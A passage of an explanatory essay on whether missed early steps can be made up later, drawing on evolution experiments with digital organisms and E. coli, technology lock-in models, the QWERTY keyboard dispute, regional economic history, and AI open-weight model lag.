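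In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) worked with digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves. Each organism's genome is a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. Copying errors change, add or remove an instruction in some offspring. Because space is limited, each newborn replaces another organism, and the programs that copy themselves fastest take over.

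An organism needs energy to run its instructions, and it gets more by performing logic functions on strings of 32 ones and zeros. AND outputs a 1 wherever both input strings have a 1. EQU ("equals") outputs a 1 wherever the two inputs match. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND, which outputs a 0 wherever both inputs have a 1, and a 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build the other functions out of NAND, and the reward doubles with each extra NAND a function needs.

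| Fewest NAND operations needed | Functions | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | NOT, NAND | 2 |
| 2 | AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| 3 | OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| 4 | NOR, XOR | 16 |
| 5 | EQU | 32 |

Each population started as 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but couldn't perform any of the nine functions. It then evolved for roughly 16,000 generations. Lenski and colleagues always rewarded EQU, but they varied the rewards for the eight simpler functions.

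| Simpler functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All eight | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All but one or two | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| None | 0 of 50 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, one for each single function or pair of functions that went unrewarded, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every environment, so it didn't depend on the reward for any particular function or pair. The drop from 46% to 34% is weak evidence that the missing rewards made EQU less likely. If they made no difference, chance would produce a drop at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.076).

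Ten populations are too few to show how much each function helped. If removing one reward had cut each population's chance of evolving EQU to 10%, there would still have been about a 65% chance that at least one of the ten evolved it. The simpler functions may therefore differ a lot in importance, even though populations could evolve EQU without the reward for any one or two of them.

When no simpler function was rewarded, none of the fifty populations evolved EQU, even though they produced more genotypes, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million when every function was rewarded. Fifty failures don't prove that EQU was impossible. If each population had a 6% chance of evolving it, all fifty would still fail about one time in twenty, and a longer experiment might have produced a success. But removing all the early rewards at least delayed EQU beyond the end of the experiment.

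The populations could replace any one or two of the simpler functions with others, but they needed some of them. Skipping one early step without harm therefore doesn't show that skipping all of them would be safe. The simpler functions may have mattered because EQU reused many of their instructions. In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined closely, the first organism to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions.

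An organism can perform a function even without a reward for it, so Lenski and colleagues also looked at the parents of the first EQU performers in the 23 successful populations. Each of the eight simpler functions was missing from at least one parent, although every parent could perform at least four of them. A parent's lineage could still have had the missing function earlier and lost it.

### Harmful steps that turned out to be necessary

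One lineage did lose a function in this way. A mutation knocked out NAND and cut the organism's expected rate of reproduction by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, it could no longer do so.

In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful when it appeared. EQU depended on that mutation in three of those five.

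Evolution can therefore include a step that reduces fitness, but the benefit has to follow almost immediately. If each organism in a line leaves half an offspring on average, the line will contain two organisms on average, including the first. In the population above, only two organisms ever carried the harmful genotype. By contrast, a firm that launches a loss-making product for the sake of a later one can survive for years.

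### An early gain that closed off a later one

The *E. coli* long-term evolution experiment provides a case in which taking a step blocked later improvement. Richard Lenski's laboratory founded twelve populations from a single strain of bacteria in 1988. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and every 500 generations they freeze a sample.

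Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, studied a sample of one population from generation 500. It contained "eventual winners", whose lineage later took over, and "eventual losers", whose lineages died out. When the researchers grew two strains of each kind together, the winners were 6.3% less fit than the losers, meaning they reproduced more slowly in competition. The researchers had expected the winners to be ahead already. At that rate, the winners would have disappeared in about 350 generations.

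To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four strains and let them evolve separately for 883 generations. The winners' first major mutations raised fitness by about 1.8 percentage points more than the losers' did, but the winners were still about 4.5% less fit. By the end, after several mutations, the winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter than the losers' on average. Although not every winner beat every loser, the winners' original takeover was not just luck.

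A gene called *spoT*, which affects the activity of many other genes, is part of the explanation. Mutations in *spoT* arose in 6 of the 20 winner lines and in none of the 20 loser lines, a difference that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. Both loser strains already carried a mutation called *topA1* in a gene that controls how tightly DNA coils, while the winners had a different mutation in that gene.

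Woods and colleagues then put each of the two coiling mutations into the ancestral strain and added a *spoT* mutation. The *spoT* mutation was highly beneficial on its own and alongside the winners' coiling mutation, but it had little or no benefit alongside *topA1*.

When the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, biologists call it epistasis. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it, later changes wouldn't depend on earlier ones.

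The case is an imperfect example of a short-term gain that brings a long-term disadvantage. *topA1* was worse than the winners' mutation in the same gene both immediately, when measured on its own, and later. The losers' early lead therefore probably came from other mutations. The *spoT* mutations can't be the whole explanation either, because most winner lines didn't have one. Woods and colleagues expect that other interactions contributed.

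The losers also kept improving when they had flasks to themselves, and they ended the replays only about 2% less fit than the winners. In the original population they died out because they shared a flask with the winners, much as Dan lost his customers to a better product. The experiment shows that one route closed, but not that the losers could never have reached the same fitness by another.

The winners overtook the losers, which also contradicts the growth equation's assumption that only the present level matters. The two groups differed in evolvability, which is how much a lineage can be expected to improve from its present level. The competition at generation 500 could not have revealed this difference, because the more evolvable strains lost.

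### A route that closed and reopened

Another of the twelve populations had a much larger opportunity from the first day. Its liquid contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, but *E. coli* can't normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, or fifteen years, this population began to do so. Once later generations got better at it, the population grew to several times its previous size.

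Either the ability to use citrate required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations had made it possible or more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by replaying evolution from frozen samples. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells descended from strains of the first 15,000 generations. Later strains produced them significantly more often, though still rarely. This suggests that one or more earlier mutations were necessary, or at least very helpful.

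Leon, D'Alton and colleagues revised that account in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018). The first citrate mutation switches on a transporter that brings in citrate, and cells need a second mutation to make full use of the citrate. Leon and colleagues gave bacteria from different points in the population's history an engineered version of the first mutation and measured how it changed their fitness.

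| Source of the bacteria | Effect of the first citrate mutation on fitness |
|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7% |
| About generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4% |

The measurements are so imprecise that the early benefit is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 0.4% is not. But they suggest the mutation was slightly useful at the start. It didn't spread then because mutations that improved growth on glucose were more useful, so bacteria with those mutations would have driven out any early citrate users before the second mutation arrived.

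By generation 10,000, accumulated changes had made the first citrate step harmful, but later mutations removed the harm. By generation 29,000, the easy improvements in using glucose had also run out, so a benefit of 2.4% was large enough to compete.

Some of the mutations that later proved helpful had spread for an unrelated reason. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that the citrate mutation's benefit depended partly on an improved ability to use acetate, a waste product of growing on glucose. Leon and colleagues recount that when researchers removed one of the mutations that improved acetate use from the earliest known citrate user, the citrate mutation became highly harmful.

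In this population, a series of ordinary gains closed a route for thousands of generations, and then further ordinary gains reopened it. But Minnich and Hovde (2025) write in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no more citrate users have arisen in the experiment in the twenty years since.

Minnich and Hovde are among the researchers who have evolved citrate users under different conditions. Leon and colleagues report that such experiments took from under one week to eight weeks, because the researchers starved the bacteria with citrate available. A starving cell benefits from using citrate even if it uses it poorly, and mutations that improve growth on glucose no longer interfere. Under those conditions, Leon and colleagues expect the first citrate step to help the bacteria regardless of which mutations they already have. The earlier mutations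 were therefore needed only under the selection pressures of the original experiment.

### Few usable orders, but no traps

Researchers can use antibiotic resistance to check every order in which a set of mutations could occur. Five mutations in one bacterial enzyme together raise resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime by a factor of about 100,000, and they could occur in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (*Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, 2006) built all 32 combinations of the five and measured the concentration of cefotaxime that stopped bacteria with each combination from growing.

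They assumed that a mutation spreads only if it raises resistance when it occurs. That assumption rules out 102 of the 120 orders. Their measurements show that only two of the five mutations help the original enzyme, so the 72 orders that begin with one of the other three fail at the first step. Another 30 fail later. Of the remaining 18, just two to four would account for half of all outcomes.

The benefit of the mutation M182T depends on whether another mutation, G238S, comes first. M182T doesn't measurably help the original enzyme, but after G238S it raises the tolerated drug concentration from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down the drug but less stable, and M182T restores the stability.

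Weinreich and colleagues found that every combination short of the full set had at least one further mutation that would raise resistance. So although 85% of the orders were closed, a population that missed a mutation at the right time could always take another useful step and eventually reach the best version.

This covers only five mutations and one drug. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review much larger maps, including one of more than 260,000 variants of another *E. coli* enzyme. That map contains many local peaks, variants that any single change would make worse. Even so, many routes led to the best variant without a deep drop in fitness.

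More possible mutations mean more ways around an obstacle. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* finds that detours, such as gaining a mutation and later losing it, help proteins improve. But Li and colleagues warn that maps of protein fitness are usually based on one simple trait measured under laboratory conditions. A variant that works there may be out of reach in nature, where the protein has other functions.

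### Can laggards count on catching up?

Less fit microbes often improve more than fitter ones in the same conditions. Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance*, call this pattern the rule of declining adaptability. The usual explanation is diminishing returns, in which helpful mutations add less fitness to a genotype that already has others.

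Suppose each of two mutations raises fitness by 10% alone, but together they raise it by only 14%. A lineage with the first mutation is 10% fitter than one without it. After both lineages acquire the second, their fitness is 1.14 and 1.10 times the starting level, so the lead has fallen to about 3.6% even though the trailing lineage still lacks the first mutation.

The pattern could also be a statistical effect. For example, a mutation might give a lineage any new fitness between 100 and 120 with equal probability, whatever its present fitness, with only improvements surviving. A lineage at 105 would then gain 7.5 on average from its next improvement, while one at 115 would gain only 2.5. Sánchez-Maroto and colleagues note that such randomness would also produce individual genotypes that depart sharply from the pattern.

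In one experiment, researchers exposed five streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* mutants to each of four related antibiotics, at concentrations that the original strain couldn't evolve to survive. Most of the 20 combinations produced resistant bacteria, so the first mutation had made further resistance possible. In five combinations, no resistant bacteria appeared. A mutant's initial susceptibility to a drug didn't predict whether it would fail to evolve resistance.

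A dead end in this sense doesn't necessarily mean that the first mutation closed off a route. The mutant with the worst record could evolve resistance to most of the drugs about as well as the original strain could. But its mutation didn't open a route that other mutations opened, so a bacterium that already had it was still worse placed than one that had become resistant to streptomycin in another way.

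Resistance can also be slow to return after a lineage loses it. In *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance*, Card, LaBar and colleagues (2019) tested strains from four of the long-term populations. These strains had evolved for 50,000 generations without antibiotics, and most had become more susceptible. If diminishing returns were the main influence, they should have gained resistance faster than their ancestor when exposed to antibiotics again. Two seemed to do so with ampicillin, but there was no statistically significant trend for any of the four drugs.

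One population had become worse at evolving resistance to tetracycline by generation 2,000. Before exposure, nearly all the strains sampled from its early history were just as resistant as the ancestor, so an ordinary resistance test would have missed the change. Populations that fall behind often catch up, but the size of the gap doesn't predict whether a particular one will.

Selection can sometimes favour evolvability. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who repeatedly forced populations of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short stretch of repeated DNA that mutates very easily and works like a switch, which let the lineage's descendants adapt quickly each time. This worked because the bacteria faced the same challenge repeatedly rather than a new one.

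Steps with no immediate value can help too. In another experiment that Li and colleagues review, researchers let mutations build up in the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein without affecting the protein's function, then selected for green fluorescence. The populations with these mutations evolved it faster and reached higher fitness than those without. A neutral step can therefore survive without a reward, unlike the harmful step before EQU.

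### What carries over to deliberate progress

Unlike evolution, people can plan ahead and deliberately work on a step that brings no benefit yet. About a billion genotypes arose in the fifty populations rewarded only for EQU, and none could perform it. Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program that performs EQU, although it can't copy itself. They could do this because they knew exactly what EQU required and what each instruction did. Researchers trying to make something new usually don't have that knowledge, so they may need useful intermediate results to judge whether they are getting closer.

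Natural selection would normally reject a step like the loss-making first product in the growth-option example. A firm can accept the loss if somebody there recognises the opportunity. A firm that funds only what pays this year gives up much of its advantage over evolution, and so does an AI program that keeps only edits that immediately improve its score.

People can also change the rewards, as the researchers did when they starved bacteria in the presence of citrate. A government that wants a technology with no early market can pay for prototypes or guarantee to buy the first version. This may replace a long series of chance preparations, but only if the chosen technology can work.

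The bacteria in these experiments don't exchange genes, so the losing lineages couldn't acquire the winners' version of *topA*. Lenski and colleagues suggest that sexual reproduction might speed up the evolution of complex functions by combining functions that arose in separate lineages. Firms can buy licences, hire rivals' engineers or abandon old designs, so foreclosure is less likely for them than for asexual bacteria. It remains a danger where copying is difficult or the earlier choice is expensive to undo.

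Evolution has the advantage of many attempts. Even with every function rewarded, more than half of the digital populations never evolved EQU. A biologist can accept those odds by starting fifty populations, but a society has only one electricity grid to reorganise. Having many populations also let Woods and colleagues measure evolvability by letting forty of them evolve further, which takes about four and a half months at the experiment's usual pace of 6.64 generations a day. A firm comparing two technologies could similarly run a small trial of each and measure how fast they improve, instead of choosing the one that performs better on the first day.

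## Can latecomers catch up? Evidence from technologies and regions

A firm that tests two technologies can pick the one that improves faster. In a larger market, earlier buyers may have chosen between them before anyone knew how good either could become. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, set out the model of two competing techniques that Puffert describes.

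### How early buyers can settle a market

Half of the buyers in the model naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and nobody can predict the order in which they arrive. For a buyer who prefers A, the two are worth:

A: a + r·n_A

B: b + r·n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, r is the value each earlier adopter adds, and a is larger than b. This buyer switches to B once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. Buyers who prefer B switch to A in the same way.

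Suppose each buyer values their preferred technology at 1 more than the other, and each earlier adopter adds 0.4 to a technology's value. A buyer will still choose their preferred technology if the other leads by two adopters (worth 0.8), but not if it leads by three (worth 1.2). Once either technology leads by three, every later buyer chooses it. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to choose either one, which changes the lead by one.

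*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* points out that this is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet until one has no money left. If a lead of N settles the market and A is ahead by d, A's chance of winning is (N + d)/2N. The table compares the example with a market like the one Puffert describes, where a technique has to lead by more than twenty.

| | A lead of 3 settles the market | A lead of 21 settles the market |
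|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning before anyone buys | 50% | 50% |
| A's chance after the first buyer chooses A | 67% | 52% |
| Average number of buyers before the market settles | 9 | 441 |
| B's chance of winning if 60% of buyers prefer A | 23% | 0.02% |

A few early choices matter a great deal only if each adopter adds a lot of value compared with differences in taste. In the right-hand column, hundreds of people usually buy before the market settles, so luck tends to even out and the more popular technology almost always wins.

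An early lead can also fade. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier draft of the model, describes how some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best dam sites. Buyers then turn to whichever technology is behind, and the two end up sharing the market whatever happened at the start.

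### Breaking a lead

Once a market has settled on one technology, each further sale of it makes it harder for the other to catch up. In the example, a buyer who prefers the trailing technology gives up 0.2 by choosing it when it is three sales behind, 3 when it is ten behind and 39 when it is a hundred behind. To revive it, a government would have to pay each buyer more than that, so a subsidy that works early may have no effect a year later.

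A better product can also reopen the market. Suppose A is three ahead when B's maker finds an improvement worth 2 to everyone. Buyers who prefer B now choose it again unless A is at least eight ahead, and buyers who prefer A will switch to B if A's lead falls to two. The next buyer who prefers B would cut the lead from three to two, and B now has a five in six chance of taking the whole market. The same improvement would have changed nothing if it had arrived when A was eight ahead.

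Video recorders show that a latecomer can overtake a leader even when buyers benefit from compatibility. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, recount that Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977. VHS used a larger cassette, so it could record for longer at the same picture quality, and RCA advertised four hours of recording. Within months VHS was outselling Beta, even though Zenith, which sold Beta machines, had cut its price to $996, just below RCA's $1,000. VHS won on recording time, which buyers cared about, although people often cite it as an inferior product that won by luck.

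Liebowitz and Margolis also object that Arthur's buyers can neither plan ahead nor make deals. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B gains value faster as more people adopt it. If everyone's payoff depends on the final number of adopters, B is better once there are more than thirty. Buyers who know this and expect a large market can choose B from the start. A company that owns B can also pay the first few buyers to choose it and recover the money from later ones.

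This shows that a market can avoid the worse technology, but it may still fail to. If every buyer expects the others to choose A, choosing A makes sense even for a buyer who knows that everyone would be better off with B. This is why Arthur argued that rational expectations can make lock-in worse. A company with a patent on B has a reason to change those expectations, but some technologies have no owner who would profit from changing them.

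### The QWERTY dispute

The keyboard is the best-known example of a technology without such an owner. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces its layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that the type bars would jam less often. The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon eliminated jamming, and some used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

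David's explanation starts with touch typing, which came into use in the late 1880s and was first learned on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. A typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the same layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, employers had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Relearning was expensive for typists, while manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. An employer could have paid to retrain its typists on a better layout, but they might then have taken the skill to another firm.

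David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on "the wrong system". The evidence that it was wrong came largely from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The experiments suggested that the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout would be recovered within ten days of full-time work.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *Typing Errors* (1996), their version for general readers in Reason, explains what they thought was wrong with a Navy study whose figures favoured Dvorak's layout. Fourteen typists practised on Dvorak machines for 83 hours and improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%. Eighteen others practised on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first and last tests, while for the QWERTY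 typists it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. August Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one himself.

A later test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, had the opposite result. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds after switching to Dvorak. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, who improved faster. After 104 hours of training at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak than they had been on QWERTY. Studies of hand and finger movements put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points.

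These experiments are too small to show whether the true difference is zero or 5%. For someone who already types, the answer may not matter much. Suppose a typist spends 100 hours retraining, gets no useful work done in that time, and ends up 5% faster. Each later hour of typing gains her three minutes, so she needs 2,000 hours to break even, or about a year of full-time typing. At 2.6%, she would need nearly two years. At 20%, the lower end of what Apple's advertising claimed for Dvorak in the 1980s, she would need three months.

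A beginner has nothing to relearn, so even a 5% advantage would make Dvorak worth learning if its machines and teachers were as easy to find as QWERTY's. So if Dvorak is slightly better, each new generation of typists loses a little by learning QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that computer users now need little more than training to change layout, and few do. This makes a large advantage unlikely, although a beginner who learns Dvorak will still find QWERTY on other people's computers.

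Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their first users' needs very efficiently. If so, the layout wasn't a historical accident, but a layout that worked well for preventing type bars from jamming isn't necessarily the best one for a machine without type bars.

According to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested for lock-in in laboratory markets in 2009 and never saw participants stay with an inferior product. Laboratory participants can coordinate far more easily than a country's typists, employers and typing schools, so this is weaker evidence about keyboards than about small groups.

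### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people end up with the worse option even though they could have known that a better one existed and could feasibly have chosen it.

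The town choosing a heating system illustrates the difference. Building A at once was worth 15, and waiting to see whether B worked was worth 16 if B had a 30% chance of working. At a 20% chance, waiting would have been worth only 14, so the town would have been right to build A. If B had then worked, the town would have regretted A without having made a mistake, which is second-degree path dependence. At a 30% chance, building A would have been an avoidable error even if B had later failed, because the town already had the information to see that waiting had the higher expected value.

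Only third-degree path dependence implies that somebody should have acted differently, so only third-degree cases are evidence that markets make avoidable errors. David's claim about the keyboard was third-degree, since he thought employers didn't retrain typists even though retraining would pay for itself in ten days. Without the Navy's figures, QWERTY could easily be a first- or second-degree case.

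The third-degree standard is hard to meet, however, because Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of organising a switch as part of the cost of the alternative. If a million typists would each gain $100 from switching together, but getting them to agree would cost $150 per typist, staying put is not an error under this definition. David (1997) argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that Liebowitz and Margolis's classification is of limited use for studying history and misleading about policy.

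The classification helps us decide whether anyone was to blame. It is less useful for judging how much people lost by missing a step, because a town stuck with A can lose just as much in a second-degree case, where it had no way of knowing that B would work, as in a third-degree one.

### Regions with a head start

The keyboard has only one history, so nobody can observe what would have happened if Remington had gone bankrupt in 1878, as it nearly did. Regions allow a better comparison because an outside event sometimes gives only some of them a head start.

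Britain led the world in spinning cotton by machine, and its cheap yarn gave French firms little reason to take up the new technology. The wars between Napoleon's France and Britain, and the blockade, then made British yarn harder to get, especially in the parts of the French Empire where smugglers had more trouble bringing it in. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) compared regions by how much protection this gave them between 1803 and 1815. The data came from hundreds of handwritten archival sources and thousands of shipping bulletins (Juhász 2015, *What the Napoleonic wars teach us about protectionism*).

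Regions with more protection expanded mechanised spinning more, and they still had more of it long after trade resumed. They also had higher industrial value added per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not after that. So the regions without a head start stayed behind in cotton for a long time, but the gap in industry as a whole closed after some decades, perhaps because they built up different industries or because the early leaders lost ground.

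Comparing regions can also exaggerate the gain to a country. If a mill owner moves from an exposed region to a protected one, the gap between the regions widens even though France has no more mills than before. Juhász (2014), in a draft of *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, therefore compared countries. In 1850 France and Belgium still had larger cotton-spinning industries than neighbours that had not been protected. This suggests that some of the gain was new activity, though a handful of countries can differ for many other reasons.

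This is the best evidence so far that missing an early step can hold a place back even after it gets another chance. French firms were free to take up spinning before and after the wars, but while British yarn was cheap they would have lost money as they learned. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that the result is a poor guide to policy today, because multinational companies now move technology and people between countries much more easily. The argument also applies only to countries behind the technological frontier, which can still learn from the leader.

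### Towns that outlived their advantage

In the French case the protection ended but the skills and mills remained. Some American towns have kept their lead for even longer after losing their original advantage. Boats on many rivers had to stop at rapids, where people carried the cargo overland. These portage sites attracted traders, and some also attracted water-powered factories. Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied such sites in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest, including places where rivers cross the fall line, which marks the last rapids before the ocean. Nobody needs to carry cargo round the rapids any more, but the old portage sites are still important population centres.

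This design is useful because geology determined where the rapids were. A fall-line town's early lead therefore did not come from unusually able founders or from land that was good for a modern city.

Old buildings and roads might explain why the towns lasted, but then the towns should have shrunk as these wore out. Bleakley and Lin conclude, in a later paper quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that the towns lasted because of a long-run effect of where people settled rather than a passing effect of inherited capital. Suppose wages are higher in larger towns, and two sites are now equally good places to live apart from their size. One has 50,000 people because boats used to unload there, and the other has 500. Anyone who moves to the smaller one alone takes a pay cut, so nobody moves, even though all 50,000 would do just as well there if they moved together. The larger town keeps its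 lead the same way a technology does in Arthur's model.

American bombing in the Second World War destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein 2002) compared 114 cities, some heavily damaged and others barely damaged. The worst-hit cities grew faster after the war, and most returned to their former size relative to other Japanese cities within about fifteen years. They should have stayed behind if a city's size depended only on the buildings and people already in place.

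In both Japan and the American portage sites, the towns that were large before a shock were large after it. Japan's cities may have recovered because the harbours and flat land that had made them grow were still there, or because people expected everyone else to come back, so it made sense for them to come back too. The Japanese evidence fits both explanations, but the American evidence favours the second, since the portage sites stayed large after losing their natural advantage.

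A city that loses its buildings has therefore lost less than it seems to, provided that it keeps its location, its reputation and people who know how to rebuild it. A site that never became a city has no such reputation or people, and its residents can't gain them by waiting. It may be much easier to recover an early gain that was destroyed than to make up for never having had it.

### Skipping to the newer technology

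Places that start late can also overtake the leaders. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) models how this happens between countries. Like Jovanovic and Nyarko's expert firm, the leading country is so good at the old technology that a new one looks worse at first. Its high productivity also makes its workers expensive, so the new technology is even less attractive there.

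Suppose a worker using the old technology produces 10 a year in the leading country and 6 in the lagging one, and wages equal output. In either country, a new technology yields 7 per worker in its first year and 1 more with each year of use, up to 20. No firm in the leading country adopts it, because it would have to pay a wage of 10 for an output of 7. A firm in the lagging country pays 6 and makes a profit of 1 per worker. By the fifth year, each of its workers produces 11, compared with 10 in the leading country.

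Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon assume that what one firm learns soon spreads to the country's other firms, so no single firm in the leading country may want to accept a few poor years with the new technology, even though the country would gain. They say leapfrogging requires a large wage gap and a new technology that is worse than the old one at first for experienced producers, makes little use of their experience, and eventually becomes much better. In the example, if experience with the old technology raised the leader's starting output with the new one from 7 to 11, the leader would adopt it at once and stay ahead.

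*Path Dependence and Growth* groups this with models in which new technologies arrive from outside and people only decide whether to adopt them. A country that must also invent the new technology can't rely on low wages alone.

Mobile phones are the usual real-world example. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, telephone companies had built few landlines by the time mobile networks arrived, and most people got a mobile phone without ever having had a landline. So landlines were not a prerequisite for mobile phones, or for some of the services that followed. Kenyans have used M-Pesa to send money by phone since 2007. Suri and Jack (2016), in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, estimated that the service had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty.

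Countries that skipped landlines were probably at a disadvantage when broadband arrived. Early home broadband in rich countries often ran over copper telephone wires, so countries that already had them could connect homes without digging up every street. In *Broadband Infrastructure and Economic Growth*, Czernich, Falck and colleagues (2011) found that among rich countries, those with more extensive telephone and cable networks reached higher levels of broadband use. They estimated that an extra 10 percentage points of broadband use raised annual growth in income per person by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points.

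These figures come from OECD countries, so they don't measure what countries with few landlines lost. They suggest that landlines were helpful but replaceable. A country without copper wires can't get the cheap early broadband that runs over them, but it can still build fibre or use mobile broadband. Building a landline network in 1995 just for later broadband would have made sense only if it saved more than the wires cost.

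### Followers who can copy

Low wages helped the lagging country in the last example. A follower can also benefit from seeing what the leader did, and in AI this benefit can be large. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and others keep theirs closed. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its report from the previous year estimated a lag of about a year but used different methods, so the two figures don't show how quickly the lag shrank.

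A simple equation describes a follower that improves only by copying. If L is the leader's level and F is the follower's, then

dF/dt = k(L − F)

where k is the speed of copying. If the leader improves at a steady pace, the follower ends up a constant 1/k years behind. With a k of 4, it is three months behind. If the leader improves by 12 points a year, the follower trails by 3 points. If the leader's pace doubles, the gap doubles to 6 points but the lag is still three months. Hiding methods can lengthen the lag, because a k of 2 would make it six months.

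A follower that copies can start years late and end up only three months behind, because it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed attempts. A newcomer to the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, can read which ideas succeeded. Dan's delay behind Cora, by contrast, stayed constant because he had to do all the same work himself.

In the equation, the follower never passes the leader, and it stops improving soon after the leader does. A short lag is therefore good evidence that a follower can recover from missing earlier steps while somebody else is ahead, but not that it could have made the same progress alone. If every developer skipped the same step, none could recover it by copying, because there would be no pioneer to copy it from.

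### Market share and living standards

Copying also helps explain why some early leads last and others don't. The most persistent leads in these cases are in shares of a total, such as typewriter sales, cotton spinning or a country's population. One town can increase its share only if others lose some of theirs, and people have reasons to stay where most others already are. But a latecomer can use knowledge without taking it away from anyone.

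Suppose one town has 80,000 people and another has 20,000, and new technology doubles incomes in both over thirty years. The smaller town hasn't caught up in size, so a study of population would show a lasting effect of its late start. But its residents haven't been shut out of the later gains, since their incomes have doubled too and they can move to the larger town if they prefer it.

A small market share does more harm when a firm relies on sales to fund its next improvement, as when Dan's rival took the customers who would have funded his research. Copying the rival's technology cheaply can make up for this, but if patents or secrecy prevent copying, losing customers early can also leave a firm with a lasting technological disadvantage.

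## Can a missed lesson be made up later? People and neural networks

A firm that never learned a technique can hire someone who knows it. A child who missed a year of reading lessons still has to learn to read, perhaps in a class that has moved on to work that requires reading. Neural networks also have to learn skills through training, but researchers can train many copies of a network, some with a particular lesson and some without, and compare them.

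### How early skill affects later teaching

Cunha and Heckman (2007), in *The Technology of Skill Formation*, divide childhood into stages. In their main equation, a child's skill at the end of a stage depends on the parents' abilities and education, the child's skill at the start of the stage, and what parents and teachers invest during it. More skill at the start leaves the child with more at the end, which they call self-productivity. It also makes teaching more effective, which they call dynamic complementarity. For example, a child who can already read gets more out of a history textbook than one who can't.

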